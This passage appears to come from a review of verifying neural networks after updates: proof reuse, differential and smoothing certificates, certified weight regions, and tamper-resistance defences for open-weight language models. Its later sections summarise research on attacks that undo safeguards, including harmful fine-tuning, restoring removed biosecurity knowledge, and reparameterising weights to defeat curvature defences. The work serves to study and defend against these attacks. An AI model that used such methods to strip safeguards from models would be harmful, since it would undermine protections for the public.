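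FANC saves time when one template can be reused in many proofs. It gave no overall speedup for the most common robustness specification, in which every pixel can change slightly. That specification needs only one proof per image, which is too few to make up for the time spent creating templates.

### When templates stop saving time

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the possible savings. Suppose a network has L layers that all take equally long to verify, with templates after layer k, and a share ρ of the questions fall inside a template. The share of the work saved is then

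ρ(L − k) / L,

minus the cost of creating the templates and comparing each question with them. In a seven-layer network, templates after layer 2 that cover 80% of questions save at most 57% of the work. After layer 6, they save at most 11%.

Early templates would therefore save the most, but they usually cover the fewest questions. Das and colleagues explain this by counting unstable neurons, the ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative. A template must contain every value that arises in the questions it covers, so a neuron that is unstable in any of those questions is also unstable in the template. If different questions make different neurons unstable, a template that covers them all has so many unstable neurons that the verifier's bounds become too loose to prove the property.

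Templates also generally covered more questions in networks trained for certified robustness than in networks trained normally or only to resist attacks. Where they covered very few questions, an existing method that always places templates at the same layers made verification 10% slower on average. The researchers' tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample questions per image before deciding where to use templates, or whether to use them at all. It was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed method on average, and where templates covered very few questions, it was only 1.6% slower than using no templates.

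All these experiments used many questions about one unchanged network, so the measured rates and slowdowns may not apply after the weights change. The formula and the argument about unstable neurons should still apply, because neither depends on which network the template came from. Changing the weights probably makes reuse harder, because the verifier has to recheck every template, and widening a template can add unstable neurons but never remove any. These limits don't apply to IVAN, which doesn't need one box to cover many questions.

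### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification bounds how far a new network's outputs can differ from the old one's. Bounding each network separately and subtracting the results gives a bound that is far too loose. If the old network computes 2x and the new one 2.1x, with x between −1 and 1, the separate bounds allow a difference of up to 4.1, although the true difference, 0.1x, is never larger than 0.1.

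Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, avoid this by going through both networks together and tracking the differences between matching neurons. If a weight changes from w to w′ and the value it multiplies changes from v to v′, the product changes by

w′(v′ − v) + (w′ − w)v.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. ReluDiff has separate rules for passing these differences through ReLUs. If the final bound on the difference is too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region where a split is most likely to tighten it.

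As a basic test, Paulsen and colleagues checked whether verifiers could prove that a network gives the same output as an identical copy of itself. Their tool, ReluDiff, did so in less than a second. One existing tool timed out after several hours, and another could not prove it however long it ran. ReluDiff also proved 745 of 842 properties of aircraft, digit and activity-recognition networks, while no other tool proved more than 413. A follow-up tool, NeuroDiff, uses finer approximations to handle larger networks.

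A bound on the difference between the two networks doesn't prove that the new one is safe, since both could make the same mistake. But combined with the old certificate's margin, it can give a lower bound on the new network's margin. In the two-weight classifier, changing the weights to 0.27 and 0.23 adds 0.01·x1 + 0.01·x2 to the margin, which is at least 0.0194 everywhere in the square. The old worst margin was 0.005, so the new one must be at least 0.0244. If both weights are rounded to 0.25 instead, the margin can fall by as much as 0.0206, so the old certificate can't guarantee the property.

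Reusing the old result is sound here because it is still true of the old network, and the new calculation accounts for every change.

### Updating a statistical certificate

Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks because it replaces a proof about the network's internal values with a vote. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the winning class would receive at least a share p of all possible votes, with p above one half. The result of the vote is then the same for every input closer than

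σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The verifier estimates p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. It also applies only to the vote, and a single run of the network can still give a different answer.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) updates this certificate by estimating how often the old and new networks disagree on noisy copies of the input. If they disagree on at most a share ζ of the copies, the winning class still receives at least p − ζ of the new network's votes, so the certified radius becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(p − ζ). With σ = 1, p = 0.80 and ζ = 0.01, the radius shrinks from about 0.84 to 0.81.

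This saves time because a rate close to zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near a half. For the same accuracy and confidence, estimating a rate of 5% takes 41,500 samples, while estimating a rate of 50% takes 216,900. The method also reuses the original noise and the old network's stored outputs, so only the new network needs to run. When p is close to 1, estimating the smaller rate no longer saves samples, so the method calculates a new certificate in the ordinary way.

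After 8-bit rounding, the average upper bound on disagreement was 0.9% for a 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.6% for a 50-layer ImageNet classifier. After pruning the smallest 10% of weights, the average bounds were 1.0% and 0.8%. Reuse made certification up to 4.1 times as fast as starting from scratch.

Subtracting ζ always shrinks the radius, even if the new network is more robust. Either estimate can be wrong, so their error probabilities add up. If p is only 0.505, a disagreement bound of 1% brings the guaranteed share below one half, so the method gives no certificate for that input. A larger change, such as extensive fine-tuning, could have the same effect on inputs where the original vote had a much wider margin.

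## Can a whole region of weights be certified instead of a single point?

The methods for reusing proofs all start from the changed network, so someone has to run them again after every update. The alternative is to prove the property in advance for a set of weight settings, called a certified weight region. Any later network whose weights lie in the region has the property, whatever data or training method produced it.

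### The two-weight classifier with uncertain weights

The small classifier, with weights 0.26 and −0.24, has a worst-case margin of 0.005 when both inputs lie between 0.97 and 1.03. If each weight may err by up to h, the worst-case margin is 0.005 − 2h, so any error below 0.0025 is safe, as is any rounding step below 0.005. This bound certifies a region because it covers every network whose two weights each differ from the original values by less than 0.0025.

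The true safe region is much larger than this square, because raising the first weight or moving the second towards zero increases the margin. Retraining to 0.27 and −0.23 is therefore safe, even though those weights lie outside the square. The property holds whenever the first weight is above 0.2575 and the second is between −0.2425 and 0. A developer who certified this lopsided box, which includes the retrained weights, could permit many more updates.

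### Why deep networks are harder

In a deep network, an error in one layer's weights can grow as it passes through the later layers. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bounded this effect for a fixed input. If every weight in one hidden layer may err by ε, the margin between two classes moves by at most

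ε × S × R × D.

S is the sum of the magnitudes of the layer's inputs. R is a product with one factor for each later hidden layer, which is the largest total weight magnitude entering any neuron in that layer. D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' final weights. With ε = 0.001, S = 100, a single later hidden layer with R = 5, and D = 10, the bound is 0.001 × 100 × 5 × 10 = 5, so only a margin above 5 is certain to survive. If all the layers have errors, their contributions add up.

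Tsai and colleagues also used the bound as a penalty during training. A four-layer digit classifier trained this way lost about a third as much accuracy when rounded to 2 bits as one trained normally. They measured this improvement, but bounds of this kind are often too loose to prove it. *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks* derives a similar layer-by-layer bound for a given rounding and reports that the bound overestimates the error in practical tasks. Computing the exact ranges of the neurons' values would tighten the bound, but this is NP-hard even for two-layer networks.

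Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that verification becomes nonlinear when the weights are uncertain. With fixed weights, a verifier multiplies unknown values by known constants, so each piece of a ReLU network is linear. If the weights are unknown too, the verifier has to multiply unknowns by each other. Even two neurons in a row, with weights w1 and w2 and no activation function, compute w1·w2·x.

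Wurm proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is safe for every weight setting in a box is ∀ℝ-complete. That makes it as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution, which is probably harder than verifying a network with fixed weights. This holds even for a single input and even if the box shrinks as the number of weights grows, so a tighter tolerance doesn't remove the difficulty.

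The proof relies on some weights appearing in two places in the network, as they do in convolutional layers. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard without this sharing. The theorem also applies only to exact methods in the worst case. The methods below are all sound but incomplete, and they can still certify a region when their bounds are tight enough.

### Certifying every rounding at once

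Certified regions suit quantization because rounding to a grid limits how far each weight can move. *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much a network's outputs can differ from those of any quantized version whose rounding errors stay below a chosen size. The bound covers the rounding of inputs, weights and intermediate values.

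Dang and colleagues express the problem as a bilinear optimisation, which multiplies unknowns in pairs, and solve it for provable bounds. A faster scheme based on interval bound propagation (IBP) can run during training, so the network learns to tolerate a continuous range of roundings. They obtained non-trivial guaranteed accuracy for several network designs on data including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training with the bounds also made networks significantly more robust to quantization.

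CACTUS, the compression-aware training method, searches for a damaging weight change but may miss the worst one, whereas Dang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the worst case. An engineer can choose the rounding method later, provided it keeps the weight change within the size limit. The proof covers a finite dataset, so it doesn't automatically extend to new images.

### Nested boxes for a sequence of tasks

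Fine-tuning has no grid to limit how far the weights move, so the training procedure has to impose a limit. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) does this for continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones.

InterContiNet gives each weight a centre and a radius, which together define a box of possible weights. It trains the centres on a task as usual and sets each radius to the largest value allowed. It then shrinks the radii until the worst-case accuracy over the whole box reaches a chosen share of the network's actual accuracy. The box for the next task must lie inside this one, so every later network lies inside the first box.

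In one experiment, the network was 95.3% accurate after the first task. With the share set to 95%, its accuracy on that task could never fall below 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%. A higher share gives a stronger guarantee but a smaller box, which leaves less room to learn.

The table compares InterContiNet with the best uncertified method that Wołczyk and colleagues tested. Each network learned five pairs of classes in turn, and the figures are average accuracies over all five pairs after training.

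| Data and test | InterContiNet | Best uncertified method | Trained on everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network knows which pair | 98.93% | 97.03% | 99.74% |
| MNIST, two labels shared by all pairs | 77.77% | 84.41% | 99.03% |
| MNIST, all ten classes | 40.73% | 49.37% | 98.49% |
| CIFAR-10, network knows which pair | 72.64% | 93.03% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10, two labels shared by all pairs | 69.48% | 76.97% | 90.54% |
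| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 19.07% | 17.38% | 82.72% |

The guarantee applies only to the training images, as Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge, so accuracy on new images could fall below the guaranteed level. The program also stops shrinking the radii based on running averages over recent batches, so the guaranteed level is an estimate unless there is a final check on the full dataset.

It can also be far below what the network achieves. In one experiment with the share set to only 5%, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout, although nothing guaranteed this. InterContiNet also can't use batch normalization, a common layer that rescales values using running averages, because those averages change during later training and the method can't bound them in advance.

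### Finding the largest safe box

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, treat the search for a region as a problem in its own right. They start by defining a safe way to update a network. Let M be an update method that takes the current weights θ and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights. Let φ be a cost, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. M is δ-safe if, for every dataset D′,

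E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ,

where E is the average over inputs x and labels y from the original task. With δ = 0.1, the updated network must keep an accuracy of at least 90% on that task, even if an attacker chose the new data. The definition doesn't require the network to learn anything new, so a method that never changes the weights is δ-safe if the original network is good enough.

One way to allow real updates is to find a locally invariant domain, a connected region around θ in which every weight setting has an average cost of at most δ. Enlarging the region cannot worsen the best result available on the next task and may improve it. Finding the largest region of any shape is intractable, so in practice the search is limited to boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit.

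IBP can bound the outputs for every network in a box. Suppose a layer's weights have centre W and radius R, and its inputs have centre μ and radius r. The output then has centre Wμ and radius

|W|r + R|μ| + Rr.

The first term comes from ordinary IBP, the second from the uncertain weights, and the third from the input and weight uncertainties together. For the two-weight classifier, the three terms are 0.015, 2h and 0.06h, so the bound on the worst margin is 0.005 − 2.06h. This is slightly lower than the exact value, so it certifies weight errors up to about 0.0024 instead of 0.0025. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

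The search for a large box maximises

size of the box + λ × (δ − average worst-case cost).

The search alternates between adjusting the bounds on the weights to increase the total and updating λ, the penalty for breaking the cost limit. It raises λ when the cost is above δ and lowers it when the cost is below. Accuracy changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient, so the search instead uses the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The search can also overshoot the limit, so the program calculates a final certificate from the true accuracy over the finished box.

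In the two-weight classifier, if the first weight may move by up to a in either direction and the second by up to b, the resulting box of weights is safe when 0.97a + 1.03b is below 0.005. The search looks for the safe box with the largest area, which has a just under 0.00258 and b just under 0.00243.

In a large network, the volume of a certified box is a poor guide to how useful it is for the next task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the search enlarged the box mostll by widening the limits on weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights needed for the next task could barely change. The boxes that worked best for that task appeared early in the search. Their program therefore saves several boxes during the search and selects among them during later training.

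During an update, the program moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. For example, one box lets each weight of the small classifier move by up to 0.0024. If training proposes 0.25 and −0.25, the program changes them to 0.2576 and −0.2424, which keeps the worst margin positive, at 0.0002. Unlike the heuristic projections used to protect refusals, this projection always produces weights that the proof covers, whatever path training takes. For several tasks, the program keeps the weights inside the overlap of all the boxes.

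### From a sample to all inputs

A safe update is defined by an average over every input the task could produce, but a developer has only a sample. For each example in the sample, IBP checks whether every network in the box classifies it correctly. If 9,500 of 10,000 examples pass, every network in the box classifies at least those 9,500 correctly.

The guaranteed accuracy can be much lower than the accuracy of any network in the box. If a box contained just two networks, each wrong about a different half of the examples, both would have an accuracy of 50%. But the guaranteed accuracy would be zero, because no example would be classified correctly by both.

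One statistical test can cover infinitely many networks if each example is scored by its worst case across the box. An example scores 1 if every network in the box gets it right and 0 otherwise. The average score over all possible inputs can't exceed the accuracy of any network in the box, so we only need to estimate that one average, even if someone chooses the final network after the test.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of the estimate. With N independent examples and a confidence of 1 − β, the true average is at most

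√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

below the measured one. For 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, this is √(4.605 / 20,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so a measured 95% guarantees 93.5%. With 1,000 examples, the correction is 4.8 points.

The calculation requires fresh examples, drawn after the box is fixed. If the search had used the same examples, it would have widened the box in directions that happen not to affect them. In the extreme case, a search with a single example could accept every network that classifies that example correctly, so the box would score 100% on it but guarantee almost nothing about other inputs.

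In their text, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for held-out examples, but their algorithm for continual learning searches for the box of weights on the same data that trained the network. Holding out one set isn't enough if the search uses it, so the developer needs to find the box with one set of examples and certify it with another.

Saving several boxes also requires a larger statistical correction. The MNIST search ran for 200 steps and saved ten boxes, one every 20 steps. For all ten certificates to hold together with 99% confidence, each must hold with 99.9% confidence, which raises the correction for 10,000 examples from 1.5 to 1.9 points.

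### How much the experiments certify

On the MNIST sequence of digit pairs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. In the test with all ten classes, its accuracy was competitive with that of uncertified methods and had a guaranteed minimum. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 for the search, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

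The box could leave very little room to learn, though. In one all-classes experiment, accuracy on the second pair of digits was only 20% with the basic search. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first pair raised it to 39%, and using a sample of the second pair's data to choose which weights to freeze raised it to 73%. Results varied widely between runs. Using the sample doesn't weaken the guarantee for the first task, because it affects only the shape of the box, but a developer may not have data from future tasks.

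The CIFAR-10 experiments kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed after the first task and trained only the classifier on top of it. In the test where all pairs shared two labels, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the uncertified methods achieved in practice.

The experiments on "foundation models" also changed only a small part of the system. Embedding models from OpenAI and other developers turned comments into vectors, and a single linear layer classified the vectors as hateful or not. The researchers trained this layer on one dataset, certified a box around its weights, and then updated the layer on five other datasets. The certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the original dataset, and accuracy on the new data sometimes matched or exceeded that of an uncertified baseline. A similar experiment tested sentiment classification in several languages.

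Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe this as evidence that formal guarantees can preserve alignment in systems based on language models. The results support a narrower conclusion, because the embedding models never changed and the certified property was a classifier's accuracy. They don't show that fine-tuning a language model inside a certified region can preserve its refusals.

A single linear layer is also the easiest case for IBP. When the input is fixed and each class has its own weights, every class's score can reach its worst value at the same time, so the bound for each example is exact. In deeper networks, the bounds loosen with every layer. Changes to early layers widen the output interval most, so the search may allow almost no change to those layers. The method can run on a network of any size, but for a large one the certified box may be too small to be useful.

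The specification is limited too, since an average can hide failures on rare but important inputs. But each example that passes the test is classified correctly by every network in the box, so a developer could require particular examples to pass. Even that guarantee wouldn't cover slightly altered versions of those examples, because these experiments varied only the weights.

### Certifying every dangerous state

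For small control problems, a complete list of cases can replace the average. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) certifies boxes of weights for networks that choose actions in grid worlds. In one of these, Frozen Lake, the network has to reach a goal without falling into holes. SafeAdapt lists every position from which some available action could lead directly into danger, and requires the network's preferred action to be safe in all of them. Because the list is complete, the certificate needs no statistical correction.

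The search needs a smooth test of whether the preferred action is safe. Suppose k actions are safe in a position, and the network gives them a total probability above k/(k + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(k + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most likely action is safe. For example, if three of four actions are safe, a total above 75% is enough.

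Anisimov and colleagues trained networks on one map and then on another with the holes in different places. After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks still chose safely in 88% of the dangerous positions on the old map, but only 10% of runs there avoided every hole. With a penalty on changes to important weights, a common defence against forgetting, the figures were 94% and 60%. With SafeAdapt, both were 100%. With all three methods, the networks reached the goal on the new map every time. On a larger 8-by-8 grid, the networks trained with SafeAdapt did slightly worse than the others on the new map but remained safe on the old one.

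The guarantee covers only the hazards of the old map, so a network could satisfy it and still fall into a new hole. It also assumes the network always takes its most likely action. A robot with continuous sensor readings has too many possible states to list, and a language model has too many possible prompts.

### Keeping later changes inside the box

A developer who uses LoRA has to apply the limits to the merged weights, since those determine what the network computes. Clipping these weights one by one would destroy the low-rank structure that makes adapters small, but scaling down the whole adapter preserves it. If the original weights lie strictly inside the box defined by the limits, adding a small enough multiple of any update keeps them inside. However, a single weight near its limit can force the entire update to be scaled down sharply.

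Quantization after fine-tuning moves the weights again, so the two changes together must stay within the box. If the box lets each weight move by 0.0024 and the rounding step is 0.002, rounding can move a weight by up to 0.001, which leaves 0.0014 for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves any weight by more than that, the engineer has to check after rounding that every weight is still inside the box.

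That check is easy for anyone who has the box and the final weights, because it only compares numbers. Convincing someone who can't see the weights is a separate problem. Anyone who downloads the weights can still train them without the clipping step.

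## Can released weights be made to resist deliberate retraining?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can force later training to stay within a certified region, and the developer can't recall the copies. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules and filters on inputs and outputs no longer help, because users can run the model without them. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights.

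An attacker can overwrite every weight, so no released model can resist retraining forever. Researchers therefore define tamper resistance by how many updates or how much computation an attacker needs to restore a removed ability without ruining the model. They usually exclude attackers who have the resources to train a similar model from scratch.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a formal version. The recovery time τ(θ, A) is the first update at which attack A, starting from the released weights θ, brings the expected loss on the harmful task down to a chosen level. A certificate of tamper resistance is then a number B for which

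*for all attacks A in a stated class, τ(θ, A) ≥ B.*

One fast attack is enough to disprove such a statement, while any number of failed attacks leaves it unproved.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a defence called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). TAR first trains the model to lose some unwanted knowledge. It then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack fails. This training minimises

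λ₁ × (average safety loss after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss on ordinary data).

The choice of safety loss matters a great deal. When the researchers maximised the attacker's error, the error rose sharply in the first few simulated steps and then fell again. Training the attacked model instead to be as uncertain as possible about the next token eventually blocked the attack at every simulated step.

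The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The results after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

| Subject | No defence | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Other knowledge, no defence | Other knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
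| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR kept most of the removed knowledge from returning, but lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model.

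An average over attacks also overstates how well a defence works, because an attacker needs only one successful attack. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied for attacks that train only a few added weights, as LoRA does, and for some learning rates outside the range used in the simulations.

Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that changes as small as a new random seed, a different training program or another prompt template could overturn the original conclusions, and they warned against relying too heavily on such defences in their current state.

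Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, later retrained a TAR model at five learning rates, aiming for 60% correct answers on the biosecurity questions. At the lowest rate, the model was still near 31% after 510 updates. At the other four, it reached the target in 66 to 126 updates, about three to seven times as many as the undefended model needed. TAR therefore made retraining take longer, but the undefended model had needed very few updates.

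### What happens when the attacker keeps going

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences, including TAR. Some try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, while others try to make harmful training destroy its general ability. The survey found that in all of them the developer trains only against limited attacks, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights, and a real attacker can exceed those limits.

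Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights by continuing the same harmful fine-tuning for 3,375 updates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release. The average increase was 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, but increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so some runs changed the model little. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

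A defence called VAA was the exception. On Zephyr-7B, it kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was less capable from the start, scoring 42.5% on general questions against 66.4% for the original. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness under VAA rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so an attacker would gain little from that model. Each result comes from a single run, and VAA on Zephyr might still fail under longer training.

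Newer defences simulate broader attacks or cover more harmful examples. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that its method, PATCHER, continued to outperform other defences as the number of malicious updates grew, but the paper suggests adding simulated attackers with other learning rates and optimizers. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports that covering more harmful samples made its method block more harmless ones. The method was set to block 95% of the harmful samples used to build it. When built with about 200 harmful samples, it let through every harmless sample in a separate test, but with 500 it let through only a little over 60%.

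### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

If a model has never learned something, an attacker has to teach it to the model rather than uncover knowledge the model already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights.

Their filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a keyword list. A small language model then selects which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skips the second step and removes everything flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in the final one. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

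The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, over ten times as much training as the defences O'Brien and colleagues added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal values on harmful inputs.

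These are strong results, but the attack was small compared with the original training. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues also stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the public biosecurity questions, so the experiments don't show how well filtering would work in a much more capable model.

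Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. The researchers also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, but this brought no convincing benefit and often increased the models' scores.

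The developer has to filter the data before training begins, so using this approach on a finished model would mean retraining it from scratch. Filtering also suits knowledge better than behaviour, because a developer can remove documents about a narrow subject, but a willingness to deceive or obey harmful requests doesn't come from one identifiable set of documents.

### Slowing retraining through curvature

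Rosati, Zeng and colleagues looked for a defence with a mathematical basis. Gradient descent moves the weights by the slope of the loss times a learning rate η. The safe size of η depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Consider the loss

½(L·u² + v²),

where u and v are two weights and L is large. Each update multiplies u by 1 − ηL and v by 1 − η. If η is above 2/L, u moves further from zero every time and training breaks down. With L = 1,000 and η = 1/1,000, u reaches zero in one update, but v needs 693 updates just to halve. With L = 1 and η = 1, both reach zero at once. High curvature in one direction therefore slows progress in the others.

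A theorem shows that the largest factor by which a weight matrix stretches any vector sets a lower limit on the curvature of the whole loss. The limit also depends on the neighbouring layers and on how well their directions line up, so it can be weak if they line up badly.

The resulting method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest stretching factors in a few layers and adds layers that cancel the effect, so in exact arithmetic the model computes the same function as before. Scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, even with a multiplier of one billion.

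With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to restore removed biology knowledge in an 8-billion-weight model broke the model within about 13 updates. Training on harmful answers was harder to stop. Some runs succeeded at 10,000, and every run broke the model only when the multiplier was raised to one million. Too small a multiplier can help an attacker. In a 20-billion-weight model, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the number of updates needed to reach the target score from 580 to about 16, although at least one run damaged the model.

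The paper describes the slowdown as provable, which is true of the worst case for smooth convex losses. There, the number of updates needed grows with the square root of L, even for the best method that uses only slopes. But this doesn't prove that a given attack will be slow. If the example above contained only u, one update with step size 1/L would reach the minimum, however large L was. The paper proves that the curvature is high, but the evidence for a slowdown in real language models is experimental.

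### What an informed attacker can undo

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues then prove a limit on their own method. Suppose a network has n layers, and M is the largest stretching factor in any of them. By adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, an attacker can reduce the largest factor to

M^(1/k)

without changing what the network computes. For a 32-layer network with M = 1,000,000, choosing k = 3 brings the factor down to 100 at a cost of up to 64 added layers. If the developer raises M to 100 million, the attacker needs only 32 more layers to reach 100 again. The attacker's cost grows in proportion to model size, while the developer has to multiply M each time.

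A companion theorem extends the limit from SpecDef to all defences that leave the model's function almost unchanged and are designed to raise curvature without bound. It assumes bounded inputs and a network of linear layers separated by activation functions that don't greatly amplify differences or have large first or second derivatives. Under these conditions, only changes to the weight matrices can raise curvature without bound, so the attack applies to all such defences. An appendix extends the results to common architectures under further technical assumptions.

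The paper also concludes that no defence based only on slowing training can offer security. This broader conclusion relies partly on earlier research suggesting that other ways to slow training, such as trapping the model at a high loss, don't work. The theorem shows how much effort is enough for an attacker to succeed. An easier attack might exist, though the researchers think it unlikely.

The researchers measured the increases in size, memory use and training time on a model with 360 million weights. SpecDef itself roughly doubled the model's size. Undoing it then required a further fourfold increase for a multiplier of 100,000, sixfold for one million and tenfold for ten million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases could deter someone with a single small computer, but are unlikely to deter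 a well-funded organisation. On a model with 8 billion weights, the researchers had the resources to test only one modified layer, and undoing the defence took one to three added layers.

SpecDef also blocks legitimate fine-tuning, which is a major reason to publish weights. *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, a follow-up from July 2026, addresses curvature control for particular kinds of data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say the guarantees in this line of work hold under specified assumptions about the attack, so it is still necessary to state what an attacker may do.

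### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

Filtering removes information instead of slowing training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested whether it therefore escapes this limit. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent.

The paper's simplest counterexample has one weight. The input x is either −1 or 1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model computes a·x. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, the output is always 0, so the mutual information between the output and the correct answer is zero. For the squared loss ½(a − 1)², the slope at a = 0 is −1, so a single update with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, and the model is then always right. Because one update is enough for this model, a certificate based only on mutual information can't guarantee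 that retraining a model will generally take more than one.

Two models with the same amount of information can also respond to retraining in opposite ways. Suppose the model computes a·b·x instead. At a = 0 and b = 1, one update again gives a perfect model. At a = 0 and b = 0, both slopes are zero and gradient descent never moves. Both models always output 0, so their outputs alone can't show which one gradient descent can retrain.

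Large models contain many such products of weights. Doubling a and halving b leaves a·b·x unchanged, but a gradient step on b then changes the output four times as much, and a step on a only a quarter as much. An attacker can use this to rewrite a model so that it computes the same function but learns faster.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues applied this kind of rewriting to the published *Deep Ignorance* models, then trained each on biosecurity questions for 293 updates. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column is the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions, checked every 25 updates, first reached 60%.

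| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rewriting some of the filtered model's weights in one pass, with no extra data or training, closed the gap in training accuracy. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it slower to retrain than the original filtered model, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the biology text. A gap in retraining speed alone therefore doesn't show that filtering caused the resistance.

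These results are not enough to support the paper's suggestion that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance, because the paper compares a filtered model rewritten for speed with an unfiltered model in its original form. A fairer test would compare the fastest version of each. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model was still 6 points behind, although with 100 questions and three runs that difference could be due to chance.

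The two studies also used different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for up to 10,000 updates, while the newer study trained directly on benchmark questions, so part of the gain could be skill at taking the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark, so they removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. The newer study used the full benchmark.

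A smaller experiment suggests why an absent skill can return quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT-Tiny, to sort news articles into four categories, then trained it to unlearn two of them. It relearned the two categories in an average of 252 updates. A copy with only general language training learned them in about 75, while a randomly initialised model failed to learn them within 1,000. General language training was apparently enough to make the task easy to learn. Rewriting one of the models that had unlearned the categories cut its recovery from 280 updates to 25.

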